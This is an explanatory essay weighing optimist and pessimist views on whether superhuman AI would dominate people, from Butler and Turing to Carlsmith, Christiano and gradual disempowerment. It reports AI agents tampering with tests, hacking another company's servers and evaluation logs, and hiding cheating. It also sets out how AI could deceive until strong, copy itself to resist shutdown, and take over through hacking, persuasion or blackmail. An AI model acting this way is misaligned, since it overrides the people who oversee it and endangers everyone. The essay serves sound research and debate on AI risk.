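# Will superhuman machine intelligence dominate people? Optimist and pessimist expectations and the evidence

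## What it would mean for machines to dominate people

Superhuman machine intelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. As of late 2026, nobody has built one. Some people expect that such machines would decide what happens on Earth, and others expect that humans would stay in charge. The disagreement is older than the computer. A New Zealand newspaper printed a forecast of machine rule in 1863. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about vocabulary, because writers on all sides use "intelligence", "power" and "control" as if having one meant having the others.

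### Capability, power and domination

Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to do it. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against the wishes of others. In ordinary life, the more capable person often has less power. A shopkeeper may have an accountant who understands the shop's finances far better than she does and could probably manage them better, but she signs the cheques and can ignore his advice and buy a second delivery van. If she tires of the paperwork and gives him the bank passwords and the authority to sign for her, he becomes much more powerful without becoming any more capable. She can still sack him, but that right may be of little use if ten years later she can no longer read the accounts and knows nobody else who can.

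The accountant in this story steals nothing and may be entirely honest, so it is useful to have a separate word, disempowerment, for what happens to the shopkeeper. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to shape their own future. It can be sudden or gradual, with or without deaths.

Domination is a state in which machines decide what happens and people could not change that if they tried. Paul Christiano described such a state in his Hinton Lectures of late 2026. He co-invented the training method that made ChatGPT possible and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In his description, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans now do on Earth. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano calls this situation "AI takeover", although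 the phrase more often refers to the event that leads to it.

Because the definition mentions goals, it excludes ordinary dependence. No country could switch off its electricity grid for a year without disaster, but a grid has no aims, and the people who rely on it still decide what to use it for. The comparison with humans means that domination requires less control than science fiction usually depicts. Humans do not direct the daily lives of most animals and have never eradicated mosquitoes, but they decide whether a given forest stays standing. Machines could dominate people in the same loose way and leave most of them alone most of the time. The definition also depends on what would happen if people resisted, so domination could exist for years before anyone found out, even if the machines treated people well.

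Some bad outcomes fall outside the definition. If a dictator used obedient AI systems to make himself impossible to remove, nearly everyone else would lose their say over the future, but they would be disempowered by a human, not by machines. Machines could also surpass people at every kind of thinking and still hold no power over them, either because people never give machines the means to take power or because the machines have no use for those means.

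### Will it happen, and would it be bad?

Christiano calls the situation he defines terrible. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable, and says that even a takeover without deaths would end human self-determination. Someone could expect machines to dominate people in his sense without agreeing that this would be terrible. That judgement depends partly on how the machines would treat people and partly on values, including how much it matters for people to govern themselves if they are otherwise healthy and comfortable, and whether the flourishing of the machines counts for anything.

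The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" each combine a view about who will have control with a view about how people will fare. A pessimist, in the usual sense, thinks it likely enough to matter that people will lose control to machines and be worse off for it. An optimist rejects at least one of those two claims, expecting people to keep control of their future or to fare well if machines gain it. A pessimist does not have to be certain. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but he hopes the real figure is much lower and says that any number here is a subjective opinion.

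The roboticist Hans Moravec also expected machines to prevail, but welcomed them as humanity's heirs. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999) reviewed a book that predicted a machine takeover. Andrew thought the book's warning deserved careful attention but that its author was "jumping the gun". He argued that a breakaway faction of machines should be compared with human brains working together with loyal machines, which made a takeover look rather less likely. Few people argue both that machines will not rule people and that it would be no tragedy if they did, since someone who expects people to stay in charge has little reason to ask how bad the alternative would be. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber comes close to this position. He has predicted that advanced machines will be interested mostly in one another and will have little reason to bother with people, and he does not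 mourn that humans will no longer be the cleverest beings on the planet.

| | Machine rule would be bad | Machine rule would be harmless or welcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines may well come to dominate** | Christiano | Moravec |
| **Machines will probably not dominate** | Andrew | Schmidhuber (approximately) |

Everyone in the table except Christiano is some kind of optimist, but their reasons have little in common. Proof that machines were about to gain unstoppable power would refute Andrew but not Moravec. Moravec's case would be seriously weakened by proof that powerful machines would treat people cruelly, which would not affect Andrew's argument that loyal machines could hold off disloyal ones.

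### The idea from Butler to Bostrom

The English writer Samuel Butler made the 1863 forecast while living in New Zealand. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press that he signed "Cellarius", applied the new theory of evolution to machinery and concluded that people were creating their own successors. Butler argued that people breed and improve machines because they are useful, and that more people spend their lives tending them every year, so power shifts to the machines a little each day even if none of them is hostile. He gave two incompatible answers about whether this would be bad. He first wrote that people would probably be better off as the domestic animals of machines than in their present wild state. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.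 It is hard to tell how much of this he meant.

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, much as farmers need their cattle. He saw that this would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was a very remote prospect. His steam engines would not meet Christiano's definition because they had no goals. Butler later reworked the letter into a chapter of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in a short history of the piece.

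In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, Alan Turing argued that machines able to learn from experience would before long outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them at some stage to take control in the way *Erewhon* describes. Turing expected machines to do this through superior intellect, whereas Butler had written mostly about people's dependence on machinery. In a BBC talk the same year, quoted from the surviving transcript in Jones (2004), *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, Turing addressed the comforting saying that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. He agreed that a machine does only what people order. But the people giving the orders may not know what the consequences will be, so on this view a machine could escape human control while following its instructions.

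*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) examined how that might happen in practice. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, complained that people had dismissed Butler because they assumed they could always interfere with whatever they built. As a counterexample, he cited programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Much of his worry was that a machine might act faster than people can follow, so they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished, when it is too late to intervene. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped the line six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into such a machine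 is the one they really want.

Wiener also described how a capable subordinate can gain power while the formal chain of command stays the same. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have steered his duller Roman owner. Wiener gave no historical case, so the example is an analogy rather than evidence, much like the example of the shopkeeper's accountant.

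In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He started from I. J. Good's earlier suggestion of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, but objected that Good had not pursued its worst implication, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also did not believe that anyone could keep such a machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Vinge argued that laws against building such machines would fail too, because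 the military and economic advantages were so large that a ban would only ensure that someone else built one first.

Vinge distinguished between weakly superhuman minds, which are human-like but faster, and strongly superhuman minds, which differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at enormous speed would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. His case against confinement, the example of the prisoner in the house, relies only on speed, so it applies even to weakly superhuman minds. People have since used his word "singularity" more loosely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written that the world is already in the early stages of the singularity, but he defines it as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. That could be true without any superhuman mind,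 whereas Vinge's singularity depended on the creation of one.

Much of this rests on a premise stated by Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. Warwick (1997) argued in *Come in humans, your time is up* that humans are neither the strongest nor the fastest animals, so their dominance must come from their intelligence, and more intelligent machines will therefore dominate them. But he also wrote that if a human were born with 1,000 times the normal brain power, the rest of humanity could drown that person in the Thames one night and sleep soundly, so intelligence alone is evidently not enough. Machines differ, on his account, because they spread across networks and people come to rely on them so heavily that switching off the internet, or a missile defence in wartime, is no longer a real option. In a later interview with Christopher, he amended the premise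 to say that human dominance comes from intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it". The amendment is sensible, but it concedes much of the argument, since the power is what needed explaining. In a review of a revised edition of Warwick's book, Andrew had already observed that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it close to a tautology that the more intelligent party wins.

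The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known modern form. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of humans would come to depend on a machine superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Unlike gorillas, however, which had no say in how humans turned out, people get to make the first move. The book also supplied a threshold that earlier writers had lacked, a "decisive strategic advantage", which an AI has once any attempt to stop it would fail. If an AI's goals conflict with those of its makers before it reaches that point, it might hide the conflict until it is strong enough for resistance to be hopeless. Bostrom calls this change of behaviour a treacherous turn. The theory is hard to test because a weak system would be expected to behave well whether it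 was safe or waiting until it was stronger. Christiano later described a similar threshold in terms of the US military.

### AI systems in late 2026

AI systems could by then do work that their critics had long said only people could do. Clark describes a mostly automated system that produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in the theory of quantum computing, and improved its result twice before the proof-checking program Lean accepted the final version. AI systems could also gain some power that nobody had meant to give them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools) that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. On Christiano's reading, the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that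 the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. No known system outperformed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and none held a position from which people could not remove it. Christiano expects the danger to come from much more capable systems, though he thinks they could arrive within six to twelve months. How worrying this is depends on three questions that have recurred since Butler: whether greater intelligence brings greater power, whether machines with such power would use it against people, and whether people could keep control while the machines went on improving.

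## The case that machines would seize power

Pessimists disagree about how people would lose control. Some expect a gradual loss with no moment of conflict. Others expect AI agents to seize power from people and keep it, because people would otherwise interfere with the agents' goals. The machines would not have to be conscious or hate anyone. Joe Carlsmith, who laid out this argument step by step, gave it about a 5% chance of coming true by 2070. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Christiano is less certain than they are but expects the danger much sooner than Carlsmith did. His argument starts from how companies train AI systems now.

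### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Misaligned AI has aims that differ from those its makers or users intended. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, whether or not it kills everyone.

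Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on such risks, but he found the usual comparison with gorillas or chimpanzees suggestive at best. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the machines they build. He put more weight on the difference between an accident and an opponent. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to stop anyone from removing it. A capable agent with the wrong aims might do both, because power, resources and survival help with almost any goal. Much of the argument depends on this thesis, which is called instrumental convergence.

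Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of the six premises on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gave the premises short names in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

The possibility premise is that by 2070 people will be able to build and afford systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. The premise requires less than superhuman machine intelligence, since a system could meet this description and still be worse than people at many kinds of work. Carlsmith gave the premise a 65% chance of being true.

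The incentives premise is that people will have strong reasons to build such systems. He gave it a probability of 80%. His main doubt was that collections of specialised programs might do the same work without any of them planning like an agent.

The alignment difficulty premise holds that systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to use. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of only 40%. He expected perfectly aligned systems to be very hard to make, but the premise counts a system as safe if it behaves acceptably in the situations it actually meets, including those people have arranged to limit it. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that tests would expose many problems unless a system deceived its testers.

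Carlsmith put a 65% probability on the premise that some of these systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. He expected smaller failures to come first, so this would happen only if people responded badly to those warnings.

Disempowerment is the step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent loss of power for nearly all of humanity. He gave it 40%, since that much damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The last premise, catastrophe, is that this loss of power would count as an existential catastrophe. He gave it 95% and admitted that he had not thought about it much. He did not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over machines, and he allowed that sharing power with them might eventually be the right choice, but he objected to machines forcing that future on people who had not chosen it.

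| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The result changes in proportion to each figure. If alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 10%, the result falls from 5.1% to 1.3%. The two premises at 40% are the lowest, and a reader certain of both would get 32%. Someone who treats possibility and incentives as certain, because companies already build AI agents and compete to improve them, gets about 10% from Carlsmith's other figures.

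Carlsmith did not trust even the first digit of his estimate. His low and high guesses for each premise gave totals ranging from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also suspected that detailed visions of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, and he noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gave only the new total, so it doesn't show which premises he had come to think more likely.

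### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods or understanding. Superintelligent here means substantially better than humans at everything, including science, business and war. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

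MIRI's researchers are confident that AI more capable than any human would lead to disaster if it were built. They do not say that disaster is inevitable, since they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent anyone from building it. They are less sure about timing. They would not rule out such AI within a year or two, and they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

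Pessimists are very confident that progress will not stall at the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but a company can make an AI larger by connecting more chips. These are good reasons to doubt that human ability is a ceiling. The Go example is weaker evidence of how fast AI will improve in other fields, because a program can play millions of games against itself, while some sciences need laboratories and experiments that take time.

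MIRI also considers it very likely that a superintelligence would pursue goals, and that they would be the wrong ones. Developers adjust an enormous set of internal numbers until an AI system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims directly, and nobody can read the resulting aims off those numbers. Soares therefore says that people grow AI systems, and in the Persuasion interview *Nate Soares* he suggests thinking of them as strange alien organisms. He cites users' reports of a coding model that altered the tests meant to check its work, apologised when they objected, then altered the tests again and hid what it had done. Soares takes this as a sign that the model in some sense knew what its users wanted and did something else. Such anecdotes cannot show how often this happens, but they illustrate how a model could understand an instruction without being motivated to follow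 it.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food. People inherited a taste for sweetness, but they also enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. The taste guided people to nourishing food only while sweet things were usually nourishing. An AI system's aims might likewise match its developers' wishes in training but differ from them once the system had new options.

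On this view, very few of the aims that a system might have involve a world full of healthy people who run their own affairs. A superintelligence with almost any other aim could use the land and energy that people live on, and would have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off or build a rival. People would die as animals do when somebody clears a forest. Carlsmith's version is a little milder. He agrees that an AI system could find it useful to destroy or coerce people who threatened it, but he says a system willing to seek power might still refuse to harm people directly, if training had removed its tendency to do so.

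The large number of possible aims does not mean that training will produce a lethal one, because developers do not pick aims at random. Most possible arrangements of metal do not fly, yet engineers build aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers select for behaviour, and many different aims produce the same behaviour during training. The success of training so far is reassuring if good behaviour usually comes from good aims, but less so if it usually comes from aims that merely have not yet conflicted with it.

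Engineers usually fix this kind of problem after something breaks, but Yudkowsky thinks they will not get that chance. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he calls it a large ask to solve an unprecedented scientific and engineering problem on "the first critical try". People can test weaker systems as often as they like, but the critical try is the first one with a system strong enough to win a conflict, and if it fails, nobody can try again. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a further reason not to rely on tests of weaker systems. Yudkowsky admitted in the talk that he had no realistic plan, and his best suggestion was an international ban on large training runs.

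Carlsmith disagreed with this step more than with any other. He expected increasingly severe failures, in which AI systems might steal money or take over infrastructure before people contained them. Governments and companies would respond, much as accidents slowed the spread of nuclear power, and people have also held back from human cloning. He thought this response could fail if progress was too fast for people to learn from the failures, if safer systems cost more than their competitors, or if misaligned systems behaved well for years after release while they waited for a better opportunity. But he did not consider any of these inevitable.

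Assuming the machines exist, the probabilities Carlsmith gives his last four premises multiply to about a 10% chance of disaster. Someone who is 95% confident of disaster through the same four steps would have to give each step a probability of almost 99%.

### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Christiano finds it peculiar that people could end up in conflict with programs they wrote and ran for their own purposes. His explanation begins with training, in which a company gives a system a task, scores the result, and adjusts the system so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. If cheating scores as well as honest work and takes less effort, training can reinforce cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), a Polish account of the first lecture, likens it to a pupil who gets hold of the test answers instead of learning the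 material.

Developers can penalise a system for cheating, but only when they notice it. The system can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by hiding its cheating better, and both have the same effect on its score. Christiano says that systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly after a penalty. Developers then see fewer problems and may trust the system more than they should.

On longer and harder tasks, an agent with access to tools can not only fake an answer but also interfere with the process that produces its score. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something like this when they looked for information about their own evaluation and tampered with logs. Antena 3's *„Nașul AI” îi avertizează pe liderii UE*, a Romanian news report, quotes Christiano's warning that future agents may go further and come to see humans as an obstacle. People can discover a cheat, cancel the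 score or switch the agent off, so the surest way for a sufficiently powerful agent to keep its score would be to take control away from people permanently.

Much of Christiano's case depends on how far small incidents can be extrapolated to large ones. In an interview before the lectures, he told BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, that such incidents had so far caused "very small-scale harms", but that the same behaviour in very powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might do irreversible damage. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks many people would dispute this extrapolation. Zvi accepts Christiano's reasoning but lists ways for an incident to end better. An agent might get its reward and have no further reason to control the computers, it might judge a wider takeover too risky, or people might notice in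 time. Christiano thinks each of these becomes less likely as agents take on longer tasks and get better at concealment, but none is far-fetched.

Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system using people's judgements of its answers, and he expects the method to break down at some point. A person can judge whether a short answer is helpful, but judging a month of work by thousands of agents is much harder. Christiano expects that people will soon be unable to follow large parts of AI development and will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. In *Paul Christiano*, an introduction to an interview with him, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for known cheats to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano does not give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling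 a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will themselves find a solution while progress is speeding up, but people would then have to trust the work of systems that may not be trustworthy.

Christiano had already raised these concerns in 2023, when he warned the audience of his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that it would be "a little bit on the crazier end". The timing has changed most since then. In his second lecture, summarised in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he described a benchmark made of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier, and now complete about 40%. He also said that AI made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine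 learning, where it would help to build the next AI systems. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and that a shortage of computing power may hold it back. He also complained that companies keep the most useful evidence private. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his, but they could not publish the data, so outsiders cannot check their conclusion.

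### Why the machines might win, and why people might not switch them off

In the second lecture, Christiano said that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster (BetaKit, 2026). These systems would be more like a large, very well-educated population than a single genius, and they could coordinate more easily than people do, since many would be copies of one another. A conflict between them and governments would be more alarming than one between governments and a single clever program in a data centre.

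Hacking is the advantage with the most evidence, because AI systems have already carried out complex attacks on companies and governments. Christiano also expects them to manipulate people, design new weapons and take over robots and other physical infrastructure. Agents without robots could still get physical work done by paying, persuading or blackmailing people, as Carlsmith observed. Agents that had copied themselves to many places would be less vulnerable to retaliation than a country is, and a biological weapon would not infect them. Carlsmith also pointed out that people have an advantage of their own, because they built nearly all of the world's infrastructure for their own use.

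Carlsmith thought that a misaligned system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people wanted. The early stages of a takeover might therefore not look like a conflict. By the time anyone had a reason to shut the system down, many people might want to keep it running.

Christiano's doubts about shutting AI systems down are mostly about people. A company or country that stopped using them would be at a disadvantage against those that carried on, so each would want the others to stop first. A great many people would have to agree to a shutdown, and AI systems that are good at persuasion could disrupt that agreement. Stopping early is also difficult because a thief could copy a trained model's weights, the large file of numbers that makes up the model, and run it elsewhere. Christiano fears that if a cautious company paused, China might steal its weights,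 and the company could then no longer slow down without falling behind. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets.

Copies also make it harder to shut a system down late. Carlsmith imagined a system with so many backups that people could not destroy them all without turning off the internet or wrecking every existing computer. A government could do some of that, but the damage would be appalling, so it would have to be very sure of the danger first.

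### Is it a mistake to multiply the premises?

Multiplying six probabilities below 100% gives a result lower than any of them, and adding premises usually lowers it further. Since most people hesitate to call any single step 99% likely, an author can make almost any prediction look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. It is also hard to assume the earlier premises are true when estimating a later one. Someone who really imagined a world in which AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage despite earlier warnings might give humanity worse odds of recovering than they would give today.

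Carlsmith knew about these problems, and also knew that his conclusion could be true even if some of his premises were false. A laboratory might build dangerous agents out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacked one of his three properties might seek power anyway. Multiplying his six probabilities therefore gives a lower bound on the risk he was estimating, even if all six are right, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two to allow for this.

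*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to Carlsmith's framing. Carlsmith asked what would have to happen for humanity to suffer a catastrophe, but Eli thought it might be better to ask what would have to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. He noted that Soares had a similar concern and preferred to think of the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause catastrophe. The choice of question can reverse the answer: if lasting safety required five things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the others, the chance of safety would be only 33%.

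Carlsmith replied in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that refusing to divide a claim into parts is also risky, because it can hide how many conditions must be met. He also reworked the argument with three premises instead of six, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is not strong evidence, because he had tried to keep his figures consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

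People sometimes defend the higher estimates by listing the many ways machines could win. In Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman suggests cyberattacks on infrastructure, the threat of biological weapons, mechanical armies, and offers of technology to countries that cooperate. He argues that if an event is likely, examples of it should not be hard to describe. But his scenarios begin with AI systems already motivated to take over. Having many routes to takeover makes Carlsmith's disempowerment premise more likely but does not change the probability of his other premises. Even if that premise were certain, Carlsmith's overall estimate would rise only to 12.8%.

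If Thorstad is right, the total may be too high. He points out that the leading arguments that alignment is hard and that machines would seek power both appeal to instrumental convergence, the thesis that power would be useful for nearly any goal worth giving a machine. He adds that the argument needs a strong form of this thesis, on which agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. That is much harder to show than that power is useful.

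A shared assumption can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose the strong thesis has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each of the two premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, and if it is false, both premises are false. The chance that both hold is then 50% × 80% × 80%, or 32%. Someone who took the thesis for granted would get 64%. Someone who correctly gave each premise a 40% chance, but multiplied the two as if they were independent, would get 16%. Carlsmith avoids the second mistake because he estimates each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, but this method does not correct for too much confidence in the thesis.

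The same problem affects the other versions. Christiano can point to AI systems that cheat, which is evidence that alignment is difficult whether or not nearly every goal would lead an agent to seek power. But to conclude that an AI would overpower a government, he has to assume that controlling people would help an agent protect its score, and that the agent would go that far to protect it.

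## The case that people would lose power without any seizure

Carlsmith and Christiano both assume that some AI systems would act against the people who run them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power even if every system did what its owner asked. Companies, governments and ordinary users would hand work to machines because the machines did it better or more cheaply, and each decision would make sense to whoever made it. Eventually the institutions that run society would no longer need people, and people would have little influence over them.

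### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that these institutions mostly produce things that people want, though often badly and never for everyone. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the institutions also rely on human work and thought, so an institution that treats people badly enough tends to damage itself. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this reliance helps people more than their deliberate efforts do. It is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

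In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. The economy is largely people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. If machines did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work, but AI might be able to do that work too. Companies and workers who expected this would stop investing in skills that machines were about to acquire, which would bring the change forward.

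States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made governments more responsive. A government that wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. A state that taxed AI companies instead of wages, and used machines as police, would have less to fear from its citizens. It might also be able to predict protests and break them up before they grew.

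Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so very destructive ones tended to disappear along with the communities that adopted them. Machines that write, recommend and repeat ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies would then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people also helped spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so the case shows only that machines can help keep a cultural pattern alive. AI companions may matter more, because they offer as much patience and affection as anyone wants, and people may give them the attention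 they used to give one another.

### How one loss leads to another

Voters who lost their wages to machines could ask the state to protect them. But economic power also brings political influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades shaping government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of those profits lobbying against limits on automation, which would let them profit further. Some remedies would also leave people vulnerable in a different way. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would still have money to spend, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

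Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people might be richer than today but have less and less say over what companies and governments do. In the absolute kind, they would struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy grew, because machines would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, but they give no probability. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal guess was a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction.

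Permanence is harder to establish than a loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets the standard that people must lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so growing automation alone is not enough. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be permanent because past regimes, however brutal, still ran on human labour and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. A state and an economy run by machines would not collapse for that reason. People would then have lost one way of regaining influence, but they might have used another before that point.

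Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out how people would respond. All the feedback in it makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, because people act on what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can empty it, and people who expect AI to replace them might likewise organise against it long before it could. This is a fair criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that competition would gradually weaken it. Jedlička does not show that the resisters would win. Their chances depend heavily on when they start, because a strike works only while somebody still needs the strikers' work. In the relative version, people would be getting richer while strikes could still work, so they might see little reason to strike.

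### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources rather than from taxing their citizens. Such a government can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. The comparison fits well in that these states can be rich without needing most of their citizens' work, and their citizens often have little say in government.

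Oil states are a poor guide to how well people would live. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, claims that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies. Their citizens are closer to relative disempowerment, since many live comfortably but cannot vote their rulers out. Norway had a working democracy before it found oil and still has one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that citizens did not earn. But Norway also still taxes and needs its workers.

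AI could weaken citizens more than oil does. An oil state still needs human soldiers, officials and engineers, even if many of the engineers come from abroad, and its rulers have to consider what those people will put up with. A state with enough capable machines could do without them. The tax paper recommends that governments pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. This advice makes sense even though the paper's description of oil states does not.

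### Competition between firms, states and machines

Competition could push companies to hand decisions to AI even if they would prefer to keep people in charge. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines firms that at first check everything their AI systems do. After months or years without needing to correct anything, they drop the checks to save money. Later they give the systems vaguer instructions, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. In this scenario, firms and countries that refuse to do the same fall behind their competitors.

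*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first have to compete with other people who use AI assistants. If these users leave too many judgements to their assistants but still get more done, their work will displace work that better reflects human values. Firms' measured gains from AI are still mixed, and new technology often spreads slowly, so this pressure could take decades to build.

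Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that automated warfare leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, so states might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several states have given assurances against this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, especially a weaker one that was falling behind. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch.

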